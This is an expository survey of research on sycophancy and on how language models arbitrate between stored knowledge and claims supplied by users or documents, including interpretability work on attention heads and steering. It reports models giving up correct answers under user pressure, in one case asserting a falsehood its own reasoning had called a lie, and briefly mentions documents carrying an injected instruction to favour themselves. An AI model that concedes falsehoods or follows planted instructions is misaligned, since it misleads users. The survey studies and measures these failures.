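log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β_P·P + δ_U·U + β_U·U·U_right + δ_D·D + β_D·D·D_right

- P is 1 if the model answers the question correctly without help, and 0 otherwise.
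- U and D are 1 when the prompt contains a user's claim or a document's claim.
- U_right and D_right are 1 when that claim is correct.

Raising e to a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which something multiplies the odds of a correct answer. The odds ratio for stored knowledge is e^β_P. For a correct claim from the user it is e^(δ_U + β_U), and for a correct claim from a document it is e^(δ_D + β_D).

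For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, the odds ratios were about 70 for stored knowledge, 7.9 for the user and 10.5 for the document. If the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly, a correct claim from the user would raise it to 89%, and a correct claim from a document would raise it to 91%. Claims mattered more where the model's knowledge was weak. Llama-3-8B answered only 32% of the mathematics questions correctly without help, and a correct claim from the user multiplied its odds of a correct answer by about 60.

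Each of the 27 models was tested on two datasets, and documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 results. The ratio of the user's influence to the document's ranged from 0.43 to 1.55 and averaged 0.895, so the preference for documents was usually slight.

Within that average, order had a strong effect, with models giving more weight to whichever claim came just before the question. On the common-sense questions, the median share of influence was 36% for the document and 20% for the user when the document came second, compared with 22% for the document and 29% for the user when the user came second. When someone objects to a retrieved page, the objection normally comes last, so an overall preference for documents may offer little protection.

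The wording may also have favoured the documents. Each "document" was a single claim with a phrase such as "documents say" attached, while the user's claims about common sense used more tentative verbs, such as "think", "suppose" or "assume". But hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for documents was about as strong in the mathematics questions, where the user's verbs were firmer, such as "calculate". When longer claims repeated details from the question, the two sources had almost equal influence.

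### Accepting right and wrong claims alike

A model that relies on outside claims can still do well if it accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. To test this, Li and colleagues used the versions with a single claim and calculated two rates:

- The correct source deference rate covers questions the model gets wrong without help. It is the share on which the model adopts the right answer when a source states it.
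- The correct parametric adherence rate covers questions the model gets right without help. It is the share on which the model keeps its answer when a source states a wrong one.

Models adopted correct claims at average rates of 0.78 to 0.90, but kept their own correct answers when given wrong claims at average rates of only 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the dataset and the source. Li and colleagues call a model "impressionable" if it adopts at least half of the correct claims but keeps fewer than half of its correct answers. Between 67% and 96% of the models met that definition, again depending on the dataset and the source.

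Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly without help, keeps 36% of its correct answers when a source makes a wrong claim, and adopts 84% of the source's correct claims. If the source is equally reliable on the questions the model knows and those it doesn't, a rough calculation shows that the source has to be right about 75% of the time to improve the model's accuracy.

The test was deliberately hard. When a model could answer correctly, the wrong claim always named the incorrect option it ranked most likely, and most models had to reply with a single letter. Telling Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, to rely only on its own knowledge still raised the survival rate from 0.45 to 0.57 without making it less likely to accept corrections. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on such mixtures of claims, which made them more resistant to wrong claims but less likely to accept corrections.

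### When a user disputes a scientific assessment

The documents in that study were only a sentence long. Koneru and colleagues used much fuller evidence in their test on the US National Climate Assessment. They had 19 models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, rate the assessment authors' confidence in each of 770 claims as very high, high, medium or low.

Each prompt included one of four levels of evidence: the claim alone, the claim with a description of the supporting studies, both of these with a list of uncertainties and research gaps, or all of these with the authors' explanation of their confidence. The user was neutral, stated a wrong rating, questioned the correct rating while proposing another, or reported that researchers disagreed with the correct rating. The wrong rating was always at the opposite end of the scale, so it was low for a claim rated high or very high.

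More evidence usually helped when the user was neutral. The next table shows accuracy when the user cited other researchers.

| Model | Claim only | With supporting studies | With research gaps added | With authors' explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |

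The first two models had scored over 50% with a neutral user and only the claim in the prompt, so the user's remark removed almost all of their accuracy, and evidence restored much of it. Under pressure, the other two models did worse when the prompt included the supporting studies, and worse still when it listed research gaps. Koneru and colleagues suggest that an isolated mention of uncertainty makes it easier for a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour.

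That explanation is plausible because the user usually argued that the evidence was weak, and a list of research gaps seems to support this. The list alone doesn't show that a claim can have gaps and still deserve high confidence. The authors' explanation supplies that judgment, and accuracy recovered in all four models when the prompt included it. For Gemma, however, the supporting studies alone had already lowered accuracy by 10 points, twice as much as the gaps did, so mentions of uncertainty can't account for the whole decline. Koneru and colleagues also didn't test directly whether this caused the decline, for example by having the user argue that the evidence was stronger than the authors thought.

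The explanation in the prompt normally states the assessment authors' confidence in the assessment's standard terms, so it usually contained the correct answer. These four models still answered incorrectly between 41% and 53% of the time, though they would have made some of those errors without pressure. Larger models did not consistently resist pressure better. When the prompt contained only the claim and the appeal to researchers, Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-4B both scored zero, while the smaller Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% with or without pressure. However, a model could nearly match that score by always answering "high", the correct rating for 53.9% of the claims.

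The pressure prompts also ended with the request "Please rate it accordingly." Some models may therefore have followed what they took to be an instruction without accepting the user's view of the evidence.

Later models do much better on at least one related task. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests whether models defend correct solutions to problems in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, when the user wrongly disputes them. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work in 98.5% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 96.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. Other recent models were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rejected correct solutions to 25.5% of the problems it had solved itself, compared with 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. A worked solution is easier to defend than a panel's judgment about climate evidence because a model can check it step by step.

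### How much movement is too much?

The climate assessment provides a right answer, so any move away from it counts as an error. Many questions have no such answer, and a user's opinion may justify a small change in the model's response. *BASIL* judges such changes against the model's own probabilities.

Atwell and colleagues ask a model how likely some outcome X is, such as two people reaching a deal, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives P*, the probability of X that the model should hold after learning E. They compare this with the probability the model actually states, both with no opinion in the prompt and with a prediction that X will happen. The prediction comes either from a third party or from the user, and the measure of sycophancy is the extra shift for the user:

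extra shift = log-odds with the user's opinion − log-odds with the third party's opinion

Without this control, a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Adding the user's opinion moved the log-odds of Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o mini by similar totals, 0.55 and 0.40. But GPT-4o mini moved nearly as far when the opinion was a third party's, so its extra shift for the user was only 0.08. Llama moved slightly away from the third party's view, so its extra shift was 0.62. From an even chance, 0.08 would raise a probability to 52%, and 0.62 would raise it to 65%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest extra shift, 0.07, of the six models that Atwell and colleagues compared before any further training.

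They also measure whether the user's opinion moves the model's estimate closer to P* or further from it. Suppose Bayes' rule gives 57%. An opinion that moves the estimate from 65% to 75% increases the error, while one that moves it from 45% to 55% reduces the error, even though the model has no better grasp of the evidence. Atwell and colleagues found both patterns, but the first follows from how they selected the cases, since raising an estimate that is already too high always increases its error. Across all cases, the user's opinion changed the average error only slightly, and in different directions for different models.

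Another problem with using P* as the standard is that it takes account of E but gives no weight to the opinion. Atwell and colleagues argue that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence, so some movement away from P* could be reasonable. The extra shift is a better measure of excess because the third party's opinion shows how much weight the model gives to the same view from someone else.

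### How the user phrases a belief

Most of these experiments express the user's view in one or a few standard sentences. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 ways of expressing the same false belief for each of 3,462 facts, and analysed 16 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families.

Du and colleagues counted a model as accepting the false belief that London is the capital of France only if it answered yes when asked whether London is the capital and no when asked whether Paris is. They asked both questions because models sometimes favour "no" whatever the question. They also dropped any fact for which the model couldn't answer both questions correctly without the false statement, so the test covers only beliefs that conflict with the model's knowledge.

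The most persuasive forms included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language, emotional appeals, citations of an authority and the tone an adult might use with a small child. Models were less likely to accept a belief phrased as a question, hedged with "might" or attributed to someone else, such as the speaker's brother.

Some of these differences are sensible. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also persuasive, but a user who writes this is asking the model to answer within an imagined situation, so accepting it is hardly sycophancy. A statement about what someone's brother believes doesn't commit the speaker to the belief. It's harder to justify giving a claim more weight because it is worded formally or as if for a toddler.

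Larger Llama and Gemma models generally accepted fewer of the false beliefs, but the differences in acceptance between phrasings tended to widen with size. A larger model may therefore seem robust in a test that uses one phrasing but be much less robust to another. When Huang and Zhang varied how confident the user sounded about the moral stories, more confident wording was not always more persuasive.

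### Long conversations

A model that withstands one objection may give way after several. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who disagreed for up to 25 turns, making a new argument each time. In 100 conversations, the user began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and in another 100 with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. They counted the tested model as having "collapsed" when it asserted the false belief or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice.

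The published rates for false beliefs include questions that the model got wrong at the start. The table below excludes those questions, so its figures are the share of initially correct positions that the model later abandoned.

| Model | False belief, by turn 5 | False belief, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
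| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% | 0% | 20% |

A five-turn test would have missed at least half of the collapses on false beliefs in three of these models, and close to half in Claude Sonnet 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better than false beliefs because safety training penalizes endorsing stereotypes, while no similar training teaches models to defend a fact against a persistent user.

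The models' written reasoning shows that they often still had the right answer when they gave in. In the false-belief conversations, the reasoning at that point contained the correct position in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek called agreeing a lie in its reasoning and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. The reasoning is good evidence that the models still had the knowledge, but it doesn't establish a single motive. A model might also concede because it has concluded that further argument is pointless.

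The outcome depended on what the simulated user said as well as how long the conversation lasted. DeepSeek collapsed on 20% of the false-belief questions by turn 5 when the user followed a fixed script of four follow-ups, and on 50% when the user responded to what DeepSeek had just said. The model's position weakened after 44% of emotional appeals and after 20% to 26% of other kinds of argument. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. The experiment also had no equally long conversations without disagreement, so it can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of length.

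Even the leading models of late 2026 can be sycophantic over several turns, though how often depends heavily on their instructions. In *FIGS* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49.2% of the sycophancy conversations with the baseline prompt and 7.3% with a prompt that emphasized facts. About 70% of its baseline failures were in the mildest category. GPT-6 Astra failed 3.1% with the factual prompt. But the factual prompt also raised Claude's failure rate from 1.8% to 12.8% on a separate set of conversations that tested whether it could validate users appropriately.

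Past conversations can make a model less likely to find fault with a user, even when the user isn't arguing. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts in which the person asking had behaved badly, and counted the replies that didn't suggest that person was at fault. With no history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time. Adding a student's conversations raised the rate by 12 percentage points, and adding a short profile of the student drawn from those conversations raised it by 45 points.

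Length alone explains some of this. Conversations of the same length that revealed nothing about the student raised the rate by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. But the profiles were far shorter than the conversations and had a larger effect in three of the five models, perhaps because they came with an instruction to personalize the reply. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the students' conversations or their profiles. These were judgments about personal conduct, so a model that flatters more with a long history may not accept false claims more often.

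## The attention heads that choose between memory and context

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from models' answers. Researchers have also traced simple conflicts through the network, mostly in small open models, to learn how a stored fact and a supplied one compete before the model answers. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can recall Warsaw from training or copy London from the prompt.

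### From the question to the next word

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced prompts like this through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. They switched off parts of the network, or blocked attention between particular words, and measured how the probability of the answer changed.

In the early layers, the feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, seems to enrich each word with related information, so the position of "Poland" comes to hold facts about Poland. Attention then moves first the relation ("capital of") and then the subject ("Poland") to the last position. In the later layers, some heads draw Warsaw from the position of "Poland", while others copy London from its position in the text. When the model was about to answer from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the stored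 answer more likely, and blocking attention to the country's name in the false sentence made it less likely.

The late timing seems to be general. Fouilhé and colleagues decoded the probabilities of the two answers at every layer in the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families, and found that the two separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

An answer that matches stored knowledge doesn't always come from memory. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence for each candidate capital, the model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the supplied sentence instead of recalling it.

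The heads add whatever they retrieve to the residual stream at the last position. The model then converts that stream into a score for every token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds between them, so each component's contribution to that difference shows roughly how far it moves the answer. Here is an example with invented numbers.

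| Source of the contribution | Warsaw | London |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that recall the stored fact | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Heads that copy from the prompt | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 7.0 |

London leads by 0.5, which gives it 62% of the two answers' combined probability. If the copying heads were a quarter weaker, they would add about 0.4 to Warsaw and 3.4 to London, and Warsaw would lead by 0.5. A model that always gives its most probable answer would then switch from London to Warsaw every time. A modest intervention can therefore reverse many answers in a test set if the two totals were close to begin with.

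### How researchers test a cause

The simplest method converts one head's output directly into scores for the two answers. This shows which answer the head directly pushes the model towards, but it misses the head's indirect effects through later layers.

Ablation does capture those later effects, and so does activation patching. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, save an activation from the first run and insert it into the second. Suppose the first prompt asks for the capital of France and the second for the capital of Italy. If inserting one layer's output from the France run makes the model answer Paris to the Italy question, that output carries information that determines the answer.

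Patching one head can also change the heads after it, so the patched head's own contribution is hard to isolate. Jin and colleagues used a stricter version called path patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a corrupted one in which a placeholder replaced the false capital. They then reran the original prompt, giving one head its output from the corrupted run and holding every other head at its original output. Any change in the gap between the two answers must come from that one head.

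### Heads that recall and heads that copy

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) scored all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B on prompts where the city given as a country's capital conflicted with the one the model had stored. Some heads consistently favoured the stored capital, and others favoured the city in the prompt. The researchers named the first group memory heads and the second in-context heads.

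They then changed a single memory head and tested the model on nearly 63,000 combinations of a country and a false capital. Without the change, the model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the stored capital 43% of the time. When they multiplied the head's output by −0.7, those rates became 86% and 4%. The negative multiplier makes the head work against the answer it normally supports, which is a stronger change than switching the head off. The result shows that altering one head can control this answer, but not that the head normally decides the answer alone.

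The opposite change was harder, as strengthening the same head raised the share of stored answers only to 50%. On a set of facts that went beyond geography, the intervention reduced both stored and supplied answers and produced more invalid ones. The words this head promotes most strongly are largely geographical, so it probably helps retrieve places rather than favouring memory over the prompt in general.

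An attention head can also favour memory by suppressing the answer supplied in the context. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small copied the false answer 96% of the time. Two of its 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the head contributions that favoured the true answer. Both attended to the false answer and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of the true one.

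Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that share from 30% to 50%.

A head that lowers Google's score and a head that raises Apple's have the same effect on the log-odds between the two, so people may call either one a memory head. The difference matters when the model can give a third answer. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment with the second sentence reworded as a question. Strengthening the two heads nearly eliminated the false answers, but true answers rose only from 50% to 64% of all replies, and about a third of replies now gave neither answer.

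Their replication also shows how much the original result depended on the prompts. The rewording alone had raised the share of true answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as the intervention on the heads did with the original format. More than half the prompts in the GPT-2 set concerned vehicles or computers, and many of those contained the true answer as well as the false one, in product names such as "Honda Aviator". In most other subject areas, false answers still outnumbered true ones after the intervention.

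Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, but the newer Llama 3.1 8B was much harder to steer. Changing its most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The choice between memory and context may depend on more heads in this model, or the method for finding the heads may miss the important ones.

### Removing one side of the conflict

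If separate heads supply the answers from memory and from context, removing one group should make the model more likely to give the other group's answer. Jin and colleagues tested this by ranking heads with path patching and setting the outputs of selected heads to zero. They tuned the number of heads to remove but did not change the model's weights.

On questions about capitals, removing context heads raised the average share of stored answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing memory heads raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. The heads identified with these questions also affected answers about official languages, countries and continents, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, for example, removing context heads raised the share of stored answers about countries only from 37% to 51%.

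Removing heads also improved recall of the correct answers by an average of 6.2% when models answered real search questions from five retrieved passages. Jin and colleagues did not measure what else the models lost, and they warn that these heads may have other functions.

### Heads that do both jobs

Most of these experiments contradict a stored fact with one short sentence. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared such prompts with prompts that support the same false answer in a coherent paragraph, and with prompts that contain no conflict. Under the simple account, a memory head should favour the stored fact in all three cases.

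Many components in Gemma-2B did not behave that way. Switching off nearly any layer's attention or feed-forward part made the stored answer less likely when there was no conflict, but more likely with the coherent paragraph. Switching off the attention part made the stored answer more likely in all three conditions in only six of the 26 layers, and switching off the feed-forward part did so in only one.

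The effect of removing individual heads also reversed. Li and colleagues picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when a single sentence contradicted the fact. By the usual test, these were the strongest memory heads. With the coherent paragraph, however, removing two of them lowered that probability. For one of those two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

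Combining helpful removals could also reduce the gain. With the coherent paragraph, the stored answer started at a probability of 0.03. Removing the one head that helped most when removed raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

According to Li and colleagues, both results occur because a head's output depends on what earlier layers have written. To show how this can happen, they built a simplified transformer with two layers and one head in each. The second head learns to recall facts and also to repeat whatever followed a trigger word earlier in the text, but it needs information from the first head to do the repeating. Both heads therefore look like context heads in a conflict. Removing the first makes the second stop copying and start recalling, while removing both destroys the recall that the intervention was supposed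 to restore.

Dividing heads into two opposed groups is therefore too simple. "Memory head" and "context head" describe what a head does on a particular kind of prompt, and a slightly different conflict may change which label fits. Li and colleagues' detailed evidence covers only a few heads in one small model, so it doesn't show how common full reversals are. It also doesn't show that every head is unstable, because their method relies on finding heads with consistent effects.

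That method, called JuICE, tests heads on all the conflict types and keeps only those that help, or at least do no harm, in each. It then runs the model twice. The first run records the chosen heads' outputs, and the second adds scaled copies of them. The adjustment therefore doesn't depend on outputs that earlier changes have altered.

Li and colleagues compared JuICE with head pruning on six kinds of fact in Gemma-2B, choosing the heads from questions about capitals. This is how often the model gave the true answer:

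| Condition | No intervention | Head pruning | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.1% | 61.2% | 79.1% |
| One false sentence | 11.3% | 41.1% | 75.3% |
| Coherent false paragraph | 0.2% | 42.4% | 73.4% |

Pruning also reduced accuracy on questions where no document contradicted the model's answer, which a test containing only conflicts would not have shown. Pruning worked much better in the two other models that Li and colleagues report in detail, which gave the true answer over 77% of the time after a single false sentence. Even in those models, it did much worse than JuICE when the false paragraph was coherent.

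### A direction that sets reliance on the prompt

If a head's role depends on its input, something earlier in the network may determine which answer it retrieves. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a candidate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a question, a false statement, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. They fine-tuned the model to follow both instructions, then patched activations between prompts that differed only in the instruction.

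Patching the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The answer did not become probable until around layer 24. Minder and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode which source to use and that later layers read this and load the matching answer.

They then looked for a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that held the choice. If h is the stream at the last position and u is a vector of length one in that direction, the intervention is

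new h = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The term (u·h)u is the part of h that lies along u. The formula replaces this part with a chosen amount, c, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the prompt, and setting it to −6 made it use stored knowledge.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both settings. The fine-tuned model did so 95% of the time with the written instruction, and 83% of the time when they removed the instruction and only set the value of c. With the same direction, the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama, which had none of this fine-tuning, scored 73%. The direction failed completely in the base model unless the prompt included examples of the task. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

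Llama probably already had this direction, because it transfers to a model without the special training. What the direction represents is less certain. Minder and colleagues found it by varying an explicit instruction, and they leave open whether it also affects how the model follows other instructions. The control also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the prompt than when the prompt changed one step of a calculation.

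Still, this may explain how a late head can recall in one prompt and copy in another, since earlier layers would have largely determined which it does. Nobody has shown what sets the value in an ordinary prompt, which has no instruction about which source to trust.

### Feed-forward layers and entropy neurons

Even when attention heads fetch the right information, later computation may override it. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied longer answers that Llama2-7B-chat had written from accurate retrieved documents. Human annotators had marked which answers contained claims the documents did not support.

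The researchers used two scores. The first measured how similar the model's words were to the parts of the document that each head attended to most. The second measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction for the next word. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the first score was higher in accurate answers than in flawed ones. Late feed-forward layers changed the predictions more in flawed answers than in accurate ones.

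Sun and colleagues conclude that the late feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge, and that the model more often loses information the attention heads have already found than fails to find it. To test causation, they added noise to the attention of heads that specialize in copying and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward layers. Each change affected the probability of accurate answers more than the same change to other components did.

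The second score is an imperfect measure of stored knowledge, because a feed-forward layer could also change a prediction by processing what the heads had copied. The finding also seems to conflict with that of Ortu and colleagues, who found that attention contributed more to the competition than feed-forward layers did. But in their experiment, GPT-2 small had to supply a single word after a near-verbatim repetition, which makes copying unusually easy. When a model writes a full answer from a document, the later layers have many more chances to change the result.

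Entropy neurons, a much smaller group of components in the last feed-forward layer, barely affect the ranking of possible next words but change how widely the model spreads its probability among them. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether these neurons also suppress copying from the context. In Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion weights, they fixed each of 12 entropy neurons at its average activity and compared the effect with doing the same to 100 random sets of neurons.

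The entropy neurons changed the source of the answer more than almost all the random sets did, but the effect was tiny. Only 0.4% of the answers that had come from memory switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. Most of the shift came from replies that had matched neither source, 2.5% of which switched to the prompt's answer. These neurons slightly restrain copying from the prompt, but they can't be the main control over whether the model answers from memory or from the prompt.

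### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

Yu and colleagues found it easier to make a model copy than to make it recall. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) examined this difference in three small models. They built a steering vector by contrasting sentences that mentioned a false answer in an irrelevant way with sentences that stated it as a fact about the subject. Adding the vector should make a model disregard the context, and subtracting it should make it copy from the context.

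Farahani and colleagues could induce copying by subtracting three times the vector at any of several positions in the text. To restore recall, they had to add thirty times the vector, and this worked only at the position of the false answer. This addition also made the models' text much less fluent. At the best layer, it raised the share of true answers on one set of questions from near zero to 66% in Gemma2-2B and 74% in T5Gemma-2B. Both effects were much weaker in a model with a billion weights.

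Part of this asymmetry may come from the prompt, which told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there. Steering them towards recall therefore meant overcoming an instruction that already favoured copying. The paper gives the same figure for Gemma2-2B, 34%, as both the rate of copying after steering and the rate of recall before it, so it's hard to compare how often the two interventions succeeded. The difference in the strength required is clearer, but it may not extend to other methods, since Jin and colleagues' pruning raised the use of memory slightly more than the use of context.

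### Context-aware decoding

Developers can also shift the balance without finding any heads. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the supplied text and compares the scores. For each possible next token y, a question x and a context c, the new score is

score(y) = (1 + α)·logit(y | c, x) − α·logit(y | x)

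Here α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The second term subtracts the scores the model assigns without the context, so the method favours tokens that the context makes more likely.

For two rival answers, let L₀ be the log-odds without the context and L₁ the log-odds with it. The formula then becomes

new log-odds = L₀ + (1 + α)(L₁ − L₀)

The method keeps the prior and multiplies the effect of the context. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers that Argentina has won two World Cups after it is given a document that lists three wins. Suppose the log-odds of "three" against "two" are −4 without the document and −1 with it. The document raises the log-odds by 3, but "two" is still more likely. With α = 1, the method doubles that increase, so the log-odds become 2 and the probability of "three" rises from 27% to 88%.

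In their tests, the method raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on passages with substituted answers from 9.6% to 37.7%. On altered proverbs, where the model is told, for example, to end "Better late than" with "early", its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Larger models gained more on these tasks, which fits the evidence that they often have stronger priors. In Li and colleagues' later comparison, however, the method lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on questions about the history of science from 29.9% to 16.9%. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) try to keep the method from making answers worse.

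Context-aware decoding assumes the context is reliable. If a false document about Poland's capital moves the log-odds of London from −4 to −1, the same calculation raises the probability of London to 88%. The formula uses only the size of the movement, not whether the document is true or whether the model's resistance to it was justified. It would treat a user's unsupported remark the same way if that remark were part of c. In the earlier example where such a remark raised the probability of Sydney from 5% to 27%, an α of 1 would raise it to about 72%, and the model would give the wrong capital.

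## Whether sycophancy shares a mechanism with other updating

Context-aware decoding would amplify a user's remark as readily as a document, and models may treat the two alike even without it. If a user's opinion and a textbook change an answer through the same components, weakening those components would reduce sycophancy but also some warranted updates. Developers could block the effect of opinions without affecting other updating if opinions act through separate components.

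### How an opinion reaches the answer

Chen and colleagues reduced sycophancy by ablating a few early attention heads, which they found by separating the introduction of an opinion from the choice of an answer. They used four-option science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly without an opinion but got wrong after a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They also ran each question without the opinion, swapping the letters of the right option and a wrong one. The model's answer might change from D to B in both versions, because of the opinion in the first and because B now labels the right option in the second.

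They then took the residual stream at the last position from the original question and patched it, one layer at a time, into each of the other two versions. They measured how much of the original answer this restored:

recovery = (log-odds after patching − log-odds before patching) / (log-odds for the original question − log-odds before patching)

The log-odds compare the original letter with the new one. If they are 4 for the original question, −2 with the opinion and 1 after patching, then patching recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of 0.5.

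With swapped letters, patching had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer onward, so the model evidently begins retrieving its answer there. With the opinion, patching began to help at about layer 12. The last position therefore holds information about the opinion several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Chen and colleagues also patched heads one at a time. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered with the opinion were largely those that mattered with the swapped letters (a correlation of 0.85), so they seem to retrieve answers in general. In earlier layers, a few heads, which they call opinion heads, mattered only with the opinion. On questions where the model had given in to the opinion, patching four of these heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was spread across more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where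 patching ten heads cut the share to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

Chen and colleagues conclude that an opinion head mainly passes on a pointer to the user's preferred answer, which later heads look up in the same prompt. Opinion heads don't just copy a letter, since eight of the ten strongest were the same when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, and when the user described an answer without naming it, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". The researchers also moved each head's output from one trivia question to an unrelated one. Retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer more likely on the second question, but opinion heads had only about a fifth of that effect.

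Bare doubt works differently from a stated opinion. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as for an opinion. Several of the others encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it. This agrees with Huang and Zhang's finding that a model's response to opinions hardly predicts its response to challenges.

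The name "opinion head" may be too narrow. To compare Llama with its base model, Chen and colleagues replaced "I believe the answer is (B)" with "The answer is (B)", which isn't presented as a user's belief. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in both models, though the tuned model's strongest heads had less than half the effect in the base model. These heads might respond to any statement that picks out an answer. Crediting the same claim to a document or an expert would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not do so.

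### Persuasive passages

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced how models change their answers in a related case, where a passage before the answer options argues for a wrong one through logic, credibility or emotion. In Llama-3, the most important component was a single attention head in layer 17. Replacing the head's output with its output from a run without the passage raised the probability of the right answer by 47 percentage points on average, and replacing only its attention raised it by 42. The head mostly copies whichever option it attends to, so the passage works largely by changing where the head attends. Earlier heads respond to key words in the passage and alter the representations of the options, which changes how much attention each option receives.

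The same pattern appeared in models from three other families. It also appeared when models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an added instruction to favour that document.

A user's opinion and a persuasive passage may therefore share the last step, in which late heads copy an option, though this is an inference from separate experiments. The match at layer 17 suggests a shared step, but the two teams may have used different versions of Llama, and matching layer numbers are weak evidence when the models differ. The earlier steps are different, since opinion heads write to the last position and the heads that respond to persuasion write to the positions of the options.

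In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël traces sycophancy in ten of eleven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, to the strongest directions of a single weight matrix in one layer's feed-forward block. Sun and colleagues, however, found that feed-forward layers contributed much less to persuasion than attention heads did. The two accounts could describe different steps of one process, or they could be competing explanations.

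### Who makes the claim

If a model treats a user's opinion as evidence, the same claim should have more effect when it comes from a better source. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 by attributing the same one-sentence claim to different sources. Each claim endorsed the wrong option that another model ranked as most plausible.

Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, and the result of a lookup tool was especially influential. Most models shifted nearly as much when the user only reported that result. When the prompt described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. In another test, the user and a source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Models that changed their answer sided more often with the source when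 it seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin.

A tendency to please the user doesn't explain why models would side with a professor against that user. The models also abandoned correct answers in response to a single sentence, so the results don't show that they weigh evidence well.

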